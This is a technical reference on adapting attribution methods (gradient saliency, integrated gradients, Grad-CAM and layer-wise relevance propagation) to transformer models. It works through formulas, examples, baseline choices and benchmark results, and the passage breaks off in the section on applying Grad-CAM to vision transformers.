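# Adapting saliency and attribution methods to transformers

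## What attribution methods compute, and what a transformer changes

Attribution methods score how much each part of an input, such as a pixel, image patch or word, contributed to one output of a trained neural network. Researchers developed the best-known methods between 2013 and 2016 for image classifiers, mostly convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across an image. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a network for translation that uses attention instead of convolution to move information between parts of its input. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that almost the same design, applied to image patches, could match or beat the best convolutional classifiers if it had enough training images.

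People kept using the older attribution methods on transformers. Each method relies on some fact about how a convolutional network computes, and only some of those facts hold for a transformer, so how well the methods work varies.

Which pixels matter to a classifier depends on which of its outputs we are explaining. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, the classifier gives a score to each class it knows, including "boxer" and "tiger cat". With the same picture and the same network, an attribution should put its high numbers on the dog when explaining the "boxer" score and on the cat when explaining the "tiger cat" score.

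Another example is a classifier that scores how positive a review is, applied to the sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is superb". The attribution has one number per token, and a reasonable one gives "superb" a positive number and "thin" a negative one. *Layer-wise relevance propagation*, one of the three methods below, produces this kind of output for text. *What is relevant in a text document?* describes it as giving each input variable one value that marks the variable as evidence for a class, evidence against it, or neither. It's less clear what number "but" should get. The word expresses no opinion itself, yet a reader takes it as a cue to discount the first half of the sentence. Attention is well suited to cases like this, where one word changes how much another counts, but a single number per word captures that effect rather badly.

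The network is a function $f$ from $d$ input numbers to one output number, and the attribution is a vector with $d$ entries. The output is usually the class score before the final softmax, which turns all the scores into probabilities. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish attribution from causal analysis, which asks how the prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature. Attributions show this only under assumptions about where the data came from, which authors rarely state. Sarpong and Commey also argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and the original definitions support this.

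### Three methods as their inventors defined them

**Gradient saliency.** Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a case where the answer is obvious. If the score of class $c$ for image $I$ were linear, $S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c$, the size of each weight would tell how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function, and the weights of that function are derivatives:

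$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}, \qquad M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|.$$

The map $M$ has one value per pixel, the largest absolute derivative over the colour channels $k$. One backward pass yields the whole map. Simonyan and colleagues use the score before the softmax because a class probability can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall. They give this reason when discussing a companion technique that synthesises an image for a class.

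A derivative measures sensitivity, or how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. This can differ from how much the pixel contributed to the score. For example, let $f = 5x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 10$. The gradient is 5 for the first input and 1 for the second, although the first contributed nothing to the output of 10. Gradient×Input multiplies each derivative by the input value and gets 0 and 10, which are sensible attributions here and sum to the output.

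**Grad-CAM.** Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stop the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of feature maps $A^k$, one per filter. Each map is a grid of numbers that records how strongly filter $k$ responds at each place in the image. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over all $Z$ positions of a map, which gives one weight per map, and then adds up the maps with those weights:

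$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p=1}^{Z} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_p}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

Here $p$ runs over the positions, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues include the ReLU because they want only the regions that raise the class's score, and they report that without it the maps also highlight other objects and localize worse. They consider the last convolutional layer the best compromise because it responds to object parts rather than edges and still keeps the spatial layout, which the fully connected layers after it lose. The resulting map is coarse (14 × 14 cells in the VGG network), and the user then enlarges it to the size of the image.

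In networks that average each feature map over all positions and feed the averages straight into a linear classifier, Grad-CAM's weights $\alpha_k^c$ equal the classifier's own weights up to a constant factor. The map before the ReLU then splits the class score, excluding any bias, exactly among the positions. For any other network, the weights are what Selvaraju and colleagues call a partial linearization of the layers above, and the map's values are not guaranteed to sum to the class score.

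Averaging over positions makes sense only if a channel represents roughly the same thing wherever it activates. Convolutional networks meet this condition because they apply the same filter across the whole image.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).** Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, begin with a requirement. The scores, which they call relevances, must add up to the output, and they must do so at every layer $l$ on the way down:

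$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}.$$

This property, called conservation, does little on its own to ensure that an attribution is meaningful, as Bach and colleagues show with a linear classifier. If each input receives a share of $f(x)$ in proportion to the absolute size of its term, the shares add up to $f(x)$, but they all have the sign of the prediction, so no input can count as evidence against it.

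The splitting rule does the real work. Let neuron $j$ receive $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ from each neuron $i$ below it, add these up with a bias to $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$, and output $x_j = g(z_j)$ for some non-linear function $g$. The proportional rule passes relevance down in the ratio of the contributions:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}.$$

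If a neuron has relevance 2, no bias, and two inputs that contribute 3 and −1, the inputs receive relevance 3 and −1. If the neuron instead has a bias of 2 and relevance 4, the inputs still receive 3 and −1, which sum to 2, and the bias receives the other 2. So the inputs' relevance sums exactly to the neuron's only if there is no bias or the user redistributes the bias's share to the inputs.

The rule also produces very large values when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.99 and a relevance of 1, it assigns 300 and −299. Bach and colleagues propose two fixes. The first adds a small number $\varepsilon$ to the size of the denominator, which limits the values but loses some relevance. The second distributes relevance separately over the positive and negative contributions, then weights the two parts by factors $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that sum to 1.

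The function $g$ appears nowhere in the split. This is why LRP copes with non-linear activations at all, and Bach and colleagues state the condition for it: the rule applies directly to any layer of the form

$$x_j = g_j\Big(\sum_i h_{ij}(x_i)\Big),$$

where each input may go through its own function $h_{ij}$, but the results must meet in a plain sum. Convolution, fully connected layers and sum-pooling all fit, and max-pooling fits as a limiting case.

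LRP and Gradient×Input are closer relatives than they look. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, rewrite the chain rule for Gradient×Input as a relevance rule. Take a layer with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_j$, and write $J_{ij}$ for the derivative of output $j$ with respect to input $i$. Of its relevance $R_j$, output $j$ then passes down to input $i$ the amount

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i\,J_{ij}}{y_j}\,R_j ,$$

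and the relevance of input $i$ is the sum of what it receives from all the outputs.

In a linear layer without bias, the derivative is the weight $w_{ij}$, so the rewriting gives the proportional rule. A ReLU passes relevance through unchanged. In a network made only of these parts, the two methods therefore give identical scores, and both conserve relevance. The rewriting is also useful for other networks, because it lets us check a gradient method layer by layer and find where relevance appears or disappears.

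### One transformer block, step by step

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, each a vector of $D$ numbers. For text, the tokens are words or pieces of words. For images, Dosovitskiy and colleagues cut the image into square patches and multiply the pixels of each patch by a learned matrix. A 224 × 224 pixel image with 16 × 16 patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 patch tokens. In front of these they put a class token ([CLS]), whose starting vector is learned and the same for every image. They also add a learned position vector to every token, because attention would otherwise treat the patches as an unordered set. Their smallest model, ViT-Base, has $D = 768$, 12 blocks and 86 million parameters.

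Write $x_i$ for the vector of token $i$ as it enters a block. The vision transformer first applies LayerNorm, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, designed so that it needs statistics from a single training case only, where the older batch normalization needs a whole batch. For each token separately, as *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) sets out, it computes the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ over the $D$ entries of the vector, and then

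$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_r = \gamma_r\,\frac{x_r - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta_r .$$

Here $r$ runs over the entries, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the gain $\gamma$ and bias $\beta$ are learned.

Attention comes next. From the normalized vector $u_i = \mathrm{LN}(x_i)$ the block computes three new vectors with three learned matrices, a query $q_i = W_Q u_i$, a key $k_i = W_K u_i$ and a value vector $v_i = W_V u_i$. It compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$, and a softmax turns the results into attention weights:

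$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_m \exp(s_{im})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j .$$

The output $o_i$ is a weighted average of value vectors. If token $i$ has scores of 2, 1 and 0 with three tokens, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and $o_i$ consists mostly of the first token's value vector. Vaswani and colleagues divide the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key vector, because vectors with more entries tend to have larger dot products. They suspected that large dot products push the softmax into regions where its gradient almost vanishes. Their concern was training, but vanishing gradients also affect attribution, since a gradient-based method receives almost no signal through a saturated softmax, however much information the attention weight lets through.

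A block runs several such computations in parallel, each with its own matrices. These are the heads. ViT-Base has 12 of them. The block joins their outputs end to end, multiplies by another learned matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the vector it started from. That addition is the residual connection:

$$x'_i = x_i + W_O\,[\,o_i^{(1)}; \dots; o_i^{(H)}\,].$$

A second LayerNorm and a feed-forward layer follow, again with a residual connection:

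$$y_i = x'_i + W_2\,\phi\big(W_1\,\mathrm{LN}(x'_i) + b_1\big) + b_2 .$$

The function $\phi$ is ReLU in the original transformer and GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, in the vision transformer. The feed-forward layer processes each token separately, so tokens exchange information only in the attention step.

After the last block, the vision transformer normalizes the class token once more and computes the class scores from it with a linear layer. It does not use the patch vectors that the last block outputs, so any image information that affects the scores must have reached the class token through attention in one of the blocks.

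Two variations are common. The original transformer applies LayerNorm after the addition, as $\mathrm{LN}(x + \mathrm{Sublayer}(x))$, so the residual path also goes through the division by the standard deviation. A transformer that generates text sets the scores $s_{ij}$ of all later positions to minus infinity, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

### Which assumptions fail

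Every step in the transformer block is differentiable, so we can at least compute gradient saliency. Grad-CAM and LRP require more than derivatives, and each has difficulty with a different part of the transformer.

Grad-CAM needs a spatial feature map, which a transformer doesn't have built in. The user can arrange the 196 patch tokens on a 14 × 14 grid and treat the $D$ entries of each vector as channels. This grid happens to be the same size as VGG's last feature maps, but a convolutional network builds locality and neighbourhood into every layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that their model uses the two-dimensional layout only when it cuts the image into patches and when it adjusts the position vectors for images of another size. It has to learn every other spatial relation from data. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the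 reshaping as a way to display the result, not as evidence of how the network represents space. They also find several candidates for $A^k$ inside a single block, from token vectors to attention matrices, but no single equivalent of the convolutional map.

LRP relies on sums, but attention multiplies two quantities, $a_{ij}$ and $v_j$, that the network computes from the input. A convolution also multiplies, but one factor is a fixed weight, so all the credit for the product can go to the other. When both factors are computed, conservation doesn't determine how to split the credit. If the factors are 3 and 4, their shares must add up to 12, but 12 and 0 meets this requirement as well as 6 and 6 does. The split matters in the earlier example of the word "but". If the network ignores "thin" because of "but", the effect of "but" may lie entirely in the attention weights, and a rule that sends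 all relevance through the value vectors will miss it. If a rule sends some relevance through the weights, the amount has to be justified.

Attention weights raise a separate difficulty because the softmax makes them sum to 1, so raising one token's score lowers the weights of the others. In the example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, raising only the last score to 2 lowers the first token's weight from 0.67 to 0.42, though nothing about that token has changed. Each weight depends on all the scores through the denominator, and a ratio of this kind is not a function of a plain sum over separate inputs. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged.

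LayerNorm divides a token's vector by a number computed from that same vector. Doubling every entry therefore leaves the output unchanged, apart from the tiny effect of $\epsilon$, which makes it hard to say what each entry contributed. Bach and colleagues had met a similar problem in convolutional networks, some of which normalized each activation by its neighbours. They noted that this operation doesn't fit the form their rule requires and suggested a Taylor approximation to handle it. This was a minor issue in the networks of 2015, but a transformer applies LayerNorm twice in every block, or 24 times in ViT-Base before the final LayerNorm. Ali and colleagues identify LayerNorm and the attention heads as the places where Gradient×Input stops conserving relevance.

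The last assumption is that grid cell $i$ of a deep layer still mostly describes region $i$ of the image, so that a score for the cell can be read as a score for the region. A convolutional layer with a small filter connects only neighbouring positions, and Vaswani and colleagues note that it takes a stack of such layers to connect every pair. Self-attention connects them all in one layer. From the first block on, a patch token can contain information from anywhere in the image, and each block mixes in more. The residual connection counteracts this by adding the token's earlier vector back in, so the extent of the mixing in a given trained network has to be measured. Wall and colleagues say that deep representations often lose the strict locality of convolutional maps.

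Mixing affects some methods more than others. Grad-CAM relies on the assumption because it stops at an intermediate layer. Treating attention weights in the upper blocks as weights on the input relies on it too. Gradient saliency and LRP don't need it because they propagate all the way back to the input.

### How researchers test attributions

Nobody knows the true attribution for a real network, so every test is indirect.

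*Perturbation tests* remove or restore input parts in the order of their scores and record how the output changes. If $S$ is a set of image regions and $m$ a mask that is 1 on those regions and 0 elsewhere, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, write the picture that keeps only $S$ as

$$x_S = m \odot x + (1-m)\odot x_0 ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $x_0$ is a baseline image, for example a black or blurred one. An insertion test adds the regions with the highest scores first and looks for a fast rise in the class score. A deletion test takes them away first and looks for a fast fall. The choice of $x_0$ matters, and a half-erased photograph may be unlike anything in the training data, so some of the change can come from the strangeness of the picture.

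*Leave-one-out tests* remove one part at a time and score it by how much the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) was an early example, covering portions of an image and observing how the classifier's output changed. Researchers often use the results as a reference for methods that need less compute. Over 2,510 images, Selvaraju and colleagues found a weak rank correlation of 0.254 between Grad-CAM and such occlusion maps, though this was higher than the 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a variant of gradient saliency. Leave-one-out tests can also miss parts that are redundant. If either of two patches is enough for the prediction, removing one changes nothing, so both score zero.

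*Localization tests* compare the map with a human annotation of where the object is. In one version, the tester draws a box around the largest highlighted region and compares it with the annotated box. By that measure, Selvaraju and colleagues report a top-1 error of 56.51% for Grad-CAM and 61.12% for gradient saliency on the same VGG network. In another version, the pointing game, the map passes if its highest point falls on the object.

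A good localization score is weaker evidence of faithfulness than a good result on the other two kinds of test, because a network may well rely on things outside the box. When Bach and colleagues applied their method to an older kind of aeroplane classifier that didn't use a neural network, blue sky seemed to count in favour of "aeroplane". If the classifier did use the sky, a faithful map would highlight it and get a lower localization score as a result.

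### Three grades of adaptation

The adaptations of these methods to transformers differ in how much invention they required. The grades below are this reference's own, and some authors might disagree with the grade given to their method.

- A **direct port** applies the old formula as it stands, and every quantity in the formula exists in the transformer.
- A **port with choices** keeps the old formula, but the user has to decide which transformer quantity plays some role in it, and different decisions give different maps.
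- A **new rule** needs a formula that the older method did not contain, with a justification of its own.

The grade depends only on the formula, not on how well the method works. A direct port can produce an unfaithful map, and a carefully derived new rule can do worse than a cruder method in a deletion test. Some cases will be borderline, mostly between the second and third grades, where a choice about which quantity to use can be hard to distinguish from a new claim about how credit should flow.

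## Gradient saliency and integrated gradients on token inputs

Gradient saliency is the easiest of the older methods to use on a transformer, though text poses one small problem. A token enters the model as an integer, its place in the vocabulary list, and nobody can differentiate with respect to an integer. But the model's first step is to look up the token's embedding, a learned vector of $D$ numbers, so researchers take the derivative with respect to the embedding $x_i$ of token $i$:

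$$g_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \in \mathbb{R}^D .$$

### From a vector to one number per token

This gives $D$ numbers for each token, and the user wants one. Simonyan and colleagues had the same problem on a smaller scale with three colour channels, and kept the largest absolute value. With 768 entries or more, the choice of reduction matters more. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, set out two common choices side by side, a norm of the gradient and its dot product with the embedding:

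$$S_{\text{norm}}(i) = \|g_i\|_1, \qquad S_{\text{dot}}(i) = g_i \cdot x_i .$$

The L1 norm adds up absolute values. Some authors instead use the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. The dot product is Gradient×Input, summed over the token's entries.

The reductions can disagree about which token matters most. Take two tokens from the earlier review sentence and give them made-up embeddings with two entries each:

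| Token | Embedding | Gradient | L1 norm | L2 norm | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| but | (2, 1) | (3, −4) | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| superb | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.4 | 4 |

Both norms rank "but" first and the dot product ranks "superb" first because they measure different things. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the L2 norm measures how much the score could change if the embedding moved a short distance in the most damaging direction. The dot product is a first-order estimate of how much the score would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. For "but", the two entries contribute 6 and −4 to the dot product, which mostly cancel.

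A norm is also never negative, so it can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Yin and Neubig left the norm out of their user study partly for this reason.

The same method name can refer to different reductions. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, "Input×Gradient" means the L2 norm of the entrywise product, which gives 7.2 for "but" and 2.8 for "superb". Other papers use the name for the dot product, which ranks the two words in the opposite order. Neither version conserves relevance in a transformer.

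For images there are two routes. One can compute the gradient for every pixel, exactly as in 2013, and pool it within each patch. Or one can stop at the patch's token vector and reduce that as if it were a word. For Gradient×Input the routes agree. If $p$ is the vector of a patch's pixels and $E$ the learned matrix that embeds it, then

$$p \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial p} = p \cdot E^\top g = (Ep)\cdot g ,$$

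apart from any contribution of the bias and the position vector. Norms have no such identity, and pooling brings a choice of its own. If half the pixels of a patch have a derivative of 1 and the other half −1, the average is 0, but the average of the absolute values is 1.

Gradient saliency is still a direct port. The derivative exists, and the need to reduce several numbers to one was there from the start.

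### Noise and saturation

The main complaints about gradients are older than their use on transformers. Gradient maps of images are often noisy and outline the relevant object poorly. In 2017 Smilkov and colleagues proposed SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added. The remedy carries over to embeddings without change, and *GrAInS* (2025), a method for steering language models while they run, includes it among the attributions it compares:

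$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x+\epsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Saturation is harder to remove by averaging. Let $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ and $x = 2$. The derivative is 0, yet setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. More generally, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) states that people usually want to know the effect of removing something, and that a gradient is a good proxy for this effect only if the model is close to linear over the whole distance. Ordinary training doesn't encourage this near-linearity, and a user who receives a finished model may have no way to check for it.

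### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan designed integrated gradients in 2017 with saturation in mind. As *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) explains, plain gradients fail a condition called Sensitivity. If an input differs from a reference input, the *baseline*, in one feature only and the output differs too, that feature should get a non-zero score. Integrated gradients meets the condition by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

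$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the example with $\min(x,1)$ and a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. In general, the scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral by a sum over a few dozen points.

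In *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, Sanyal and Ren (2021) describe the usual version of integrated gradients for text. All the embeddings move together from the baseline to their actual values, and a token's score is the sum of the attributions for the $D$ entries of its embedding.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) objects that integrated gradients still returns zero when the function is flat along the whole path, as with a ReLU unit that is inactive all the way from the baseline to the input. I don't find this objection very strong, since the output is the same at both ends and there is no difference to explain.

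Because of completeness, the scores account only for the difference from $f(x')$, so they depend heavily on the baseline. Black is a natural way to represent "no information" in images, but text has no equally natural choice. Users choose among the zero vector, the embedding of the padding token (a filler that brings sentences to equal length) and the embedding of the mask token, which marks the missing words that BERT and similar models learn to fill in.

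Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues for using the mask embedding as the baseline. He says that training never touches the padding embedding, so it could happen to lie close to some word, while training pushes the mask embedding to stand in for any word. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, also prefer the mask but suggest nearly the opposite reason, that training may have changed the padding embedding. A baseline should produce an output near zero, and at a sequence length of 100 they measured outputs of 0.07 for masks and 1.12 for padding. At length 1, the outputs were nearly the same (1.36 and 1.40).

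Neither argument makes an all-mask sentence a normal input, because BERT-style training masks only part of each sentence. GPT-style models usually have no mask token, and for these both papers fall back on padding or, in Sinha Roy and Kundu's case, zero. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* requires that the "absent" state appear during a model's training. A masked diffusion language model meets this requirement because it learns to restore text at every level of masking, up to a fully masked sequence.

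The integrated gradients formula applies unchanged to text, but the user has to choose which embedding represents the absence of input.

### Paths through real words

The interpolated points between the word and the baseline are another concern. The vector halfway between "good" and the padding token belongs to no word, and the model never saw it in training. Sanyal and Ren replace the straight line with a path that stays closer to the vocabulary. Their algorithm starts at the word and picks an anchor from its nearest neighbours. It then adjusts the anchor's entries so that each lies between the corresponding entries of the word and the baseline. The adjusted vector becomes a point on the path, and the search continues from the anchor.

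The evaluation covered three models (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) and three sets of film reviews. Comprehensiveness, one of the measures, is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the highest-scoring 20% of words are removed, so larger is better. For DistilBERT on SST2, a set of short reviews, the new path raised it from 0.248 to 0.310. Overall, the new path did better in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, and human judges also preferred its explanations.

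It is less clear whether closeness to real words produced the gain. Across all settings, closeness correlated with one of the test scores at only 0.32 on average. When Sanyal and Ren chose anchors at random from the whole vocabulary, about 90% of the improvement on that score remained for DistilBERT on the IMDB reviews.

Enguehard's results suggest that the discretized path was compensating for a poor baseline. He compared it with the straight line on the same models and datasets, using both the padding and mask baselines. Besides comprehensiveness, his tables report sufficiency, which is the fall in probability when only the top-scoring words remain (smaller is better). On these two measures, the discretized path won 17 of 18 comparisons with the padding baseline, but the straight line won 17 of 18 with the mask baseline. For DistilBERT on SST2, changing the baseline raised the straight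 line's comprehensiveness from 0.251 to 0.445, over three times the gain from changing the path.

Sinha Roy and Kundu space their points evenly along the line, replace each with a nearby word and use the mask baseline. On the same model and dataset, they report a comprehensiveness of 0.389, compared with 0.248 for integrated gradients. But their scores for integrated gradients match the ones Sanyal and Ren got with a padding baseline. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the path from that of the baseline, and Enguehard's score of 0.445 came from a straight-line path.

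Ordinary integrated gradients moves all the words in a sentence from the baseline to their actual embeddings at once, and Enguehard worries that the intermediate embeddings combine into a sentence with a different meaning. His own method therefore moves one word at a time from the mask to its actual embedding and keeps the others fixed. This did better than ordinary integrated gradients in most of his tests (comprehensiveness 0.473 in the case above), but it requires more computation as the text gets longer. Explaining BERT's predictions on 2,000 IMDB reviews took about five days.

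The extra computation looks unnecessary, though. Since only word $i$ moves, completeness gives

$$\sum_{j=1}^{D} \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = f(x) - f(x \text{ with word } i \text{ masked}),$$

where $j$ runs over the entries of the embedding. Enguehard states this identity, and the right-hand side is a leave-one-out score. Apart from approximation error and a normalization that leaves the ranking alone, one forward pass per word would give the same result without any gradients. Perhaps the best-performing variant of integrated gradients on these benchmarks is really occlusion with a well-chosen mask. If so, it also shares occlusion's blind spot for redundant words.

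### Choosing a target for generated text

The output to explain is obvious for a sentiment classifier but less so for a model that generates text, which produces a logit (the score before the softmax) for each of tens of thousands of possible next tokens.

The simplest target is the logit of the token the model chose. Yin and Neubig give the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". In such cases Gradient×Input usually gives the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word does matter, since it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the verb was "barking". They therefore explain the difference between the logits of the target $t$ and an alternative $a$, the foil:

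$$g_i^{*} = \frac{\partial (z_t - z_a)}{\partial x_i}.$$

"Dog" stands out when the foil is "crying", and "stop" stands out when it is "walking". Evidence that favours both the target and the foil equally, such as the need for an "-ing" form, cancels out. For the dot product, the contrastive score equals the target's ordinary score minus the foil's. This doesn't hold for a norm, because the gradients must be subtracted before the norm is taken.

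To test this, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, and applied rules to identify the word that determines the correct form. For example, in "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" requires the plural pronoun. On GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive scores generally ranked the determining word higher than ordinary scores did, and the advantage tended to grow with the distance between that word and the prediction. Ordinary scores didn't always do better than random numbers. Like a localization test, this test assumes that the model relies on the evidence a person would pick.

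Sometimes no single token is the right target, as when a translation could continue in several ways. Jacobian Scopes, which Liu and colleagues introduced in January 2026, covers such cases. Let $y$ be the model's final hidden vector at the position that predicts the next token, $W$ the matrix that turns it into logits $z = Wy$, and $J_t = \partial y/\partial x_t$ the matrix of derivatives with respect to the embedding at position $t$. The user picks a direction $v$, and the score is

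$$\mathrm{Influence}_t = \|v^\top J_t\|_2 ,$$

which takes one backward pass for all tokens together. There are three versions.

- **Semantic Scope** sets $v$ to the row of $W$ that belongs to the target token. This is exactly the L2 norm of the gradient of that token's logit, or plain gradient saliency.
- **Fisher Scope** sets $v$ to the direction in which a small change of $y$ most alters the whole distribution $p$ over next tokens. This is the leading eigenvector of the Fisher information matrix $W^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)W$.
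- **Temperature Scope** sets $v = y/\|y\|_2$, so it explains the length of $y$. With the direction of $y$ fixed, a longer vector gives a more sharply peaked distribution, which makes the length a measure of confidence.

The KL divergence, the natural measure of how far a distribution has moved, has a gradient of zero at the original input because it reaches its minimum of zero there. Fisher Scope therefore needs its matrix to supply the curvature instead. Keeping only one eigenvector is a rough approximation that captures about 37% of the total sensitivity on LLaMA-3.2 1B, but using 256 eigenvectors improved the test scores only slightly.

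Liu and colleagues tested six models on LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a story passage, and on German–English translation. They replaced the 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with the highest scores by zero vectors and measured the change in the correct token's log-probability. Three of the twelve combinations give an idea of the spread (more negative is better):

| Method | LLaMA-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
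|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.23 | −0.29 | −0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.69 | −1.39 | −1.34 |
| Input×Gradient | −1.12 | −1.39 | −1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.16 | −1.34 | −1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.17 | −1.55 | −0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.17 | −1.41 | −1.20 |

The best Scope significantly beat the best older method in ten of the twelve combinations. It lost to integrated gradients on Gemma-3 4B in one, and the other was inconclusive. Many of the margins are small, and the comparison slightly favours the Scopes because it takes the best of three Scopes but the best of only two older methods. Plain gradient saliency (Semantic Scope) beat Input×Gradient in six combinations and lost in the other six. The older methods may also have been at a disadvantage because Liu and colleagues reduced both to a norm, which discarded the signs. When they replaced tokens with padding instead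 of zeros, a Scope came first or tied for first in every combination, so the Gemma exception depends on how the test removes a token.

Liu and colleagues blame the poor results of integrated gradients on the start of the path, where all the embeddings are close to zero. There the gradients are large and fall mostly on the first few tokens, whatever those tokens mean. They link this to *attention sinks*, early tokens that receive heavy attention regardless of content. Normalization probably contributes too. Because it removes differences in vector length, a tiny change to an embedding near zero can have a large effect. In the *GrAInS* experiments, however, integrated gradients gave the most reliable attributions on both language and vision-language models. The tasks differ and the baselines may too, so the two results don't settle which method is better in general.

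### Gradients compared with attention weights

Liu and colleagues say that attention scores don't directly measure influence on the output, but their benchmark contains no attention-based method, so it can't show whether gradients beat the simpler option of reading the attention weights. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compares integrated gradients with attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier. Integrated gradients highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging", while rollout often favoured punctuation and the class token. This is weak evidence for integrated gradients, because Kancharla gives no faithfulness scores and judges the maps by whether the highlighted words could plausibly affect the prediction. A model might well collect information at a punctuation mark, in which case highlighting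 it would be accurate.

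## Grad-CAM on vision transformers

To use Grad-CAM on a vision transformer, the user first has to build feature maps from the tokens. We can illustrate the common method with ViT-B/16, the version of ViT-Base with 16 × 16 pixel patches, and a 224 × 224 pixel image.

### From tokens to a grid

Between any two blocks, the network holds 197 vectors of 768 numbers each. The class token comes first, and the 196 patches follow row by row from the top left.

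1. Choose a point in the network. Record the 197 × 768 array there and the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to each entry.
2. Drop the class token, which has no place in the image.
3. Arrange the other 196 vectors on a 14 × 14 grid, so that the patch in row $u$ and column $v$ is patch number $14(u-1)+v$.
4. Treat each of the 768 entries as a channel and apply the Grad-CAM formula.
5. Enlarge the map to the size of the image and rescale its values to run from 0 to 1.

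If $A_{ik}$ is entry $k$ of patch $i$, the fourth step computes

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{196}\sum_{i=1}^{196}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ik}}, \qquad L_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{768}\alpha_k A_{ik}\Big).$$

Many users leave the computation to the open-source library pytorch-grad-cam and supply only a small, model-specific function for the second and third steps. *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models*, part of the library's documentation, gives one for a model with 145 tokens, which form a 12 × 12 grid once the class token is removed. Dropping the last token instead of the first also leaves the right number of tokens, so the map shifts by one cell without any error message. The rescaling can also mislead, because it makes a map with tiny differences look as vivid as one with large differences.

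Grad-CAM does not require each entry of a token vector to have a meaning of its own. This weakens Wall and colleagues' objection that the method assumes each channel holds a meaningful visual pattern, which may not be true of token entries. The sum over $k$ is a dot product, so if we rotated the whole 768-dimensional space, the gradient would rotate with it and every patch would keep its score. Averaging does require a direction to mean roughly the same thing at every position, but this is plausible here too, because a block applies the same matrices to every token.

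### Why the last block's output gives a blank map

In a convolutional network, Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer. The obvious counterpart is the output of the last transformer block, but there the recipe fails completely. The classifier reads only the class token, so changing a patch vector at that point has no effect on the score:

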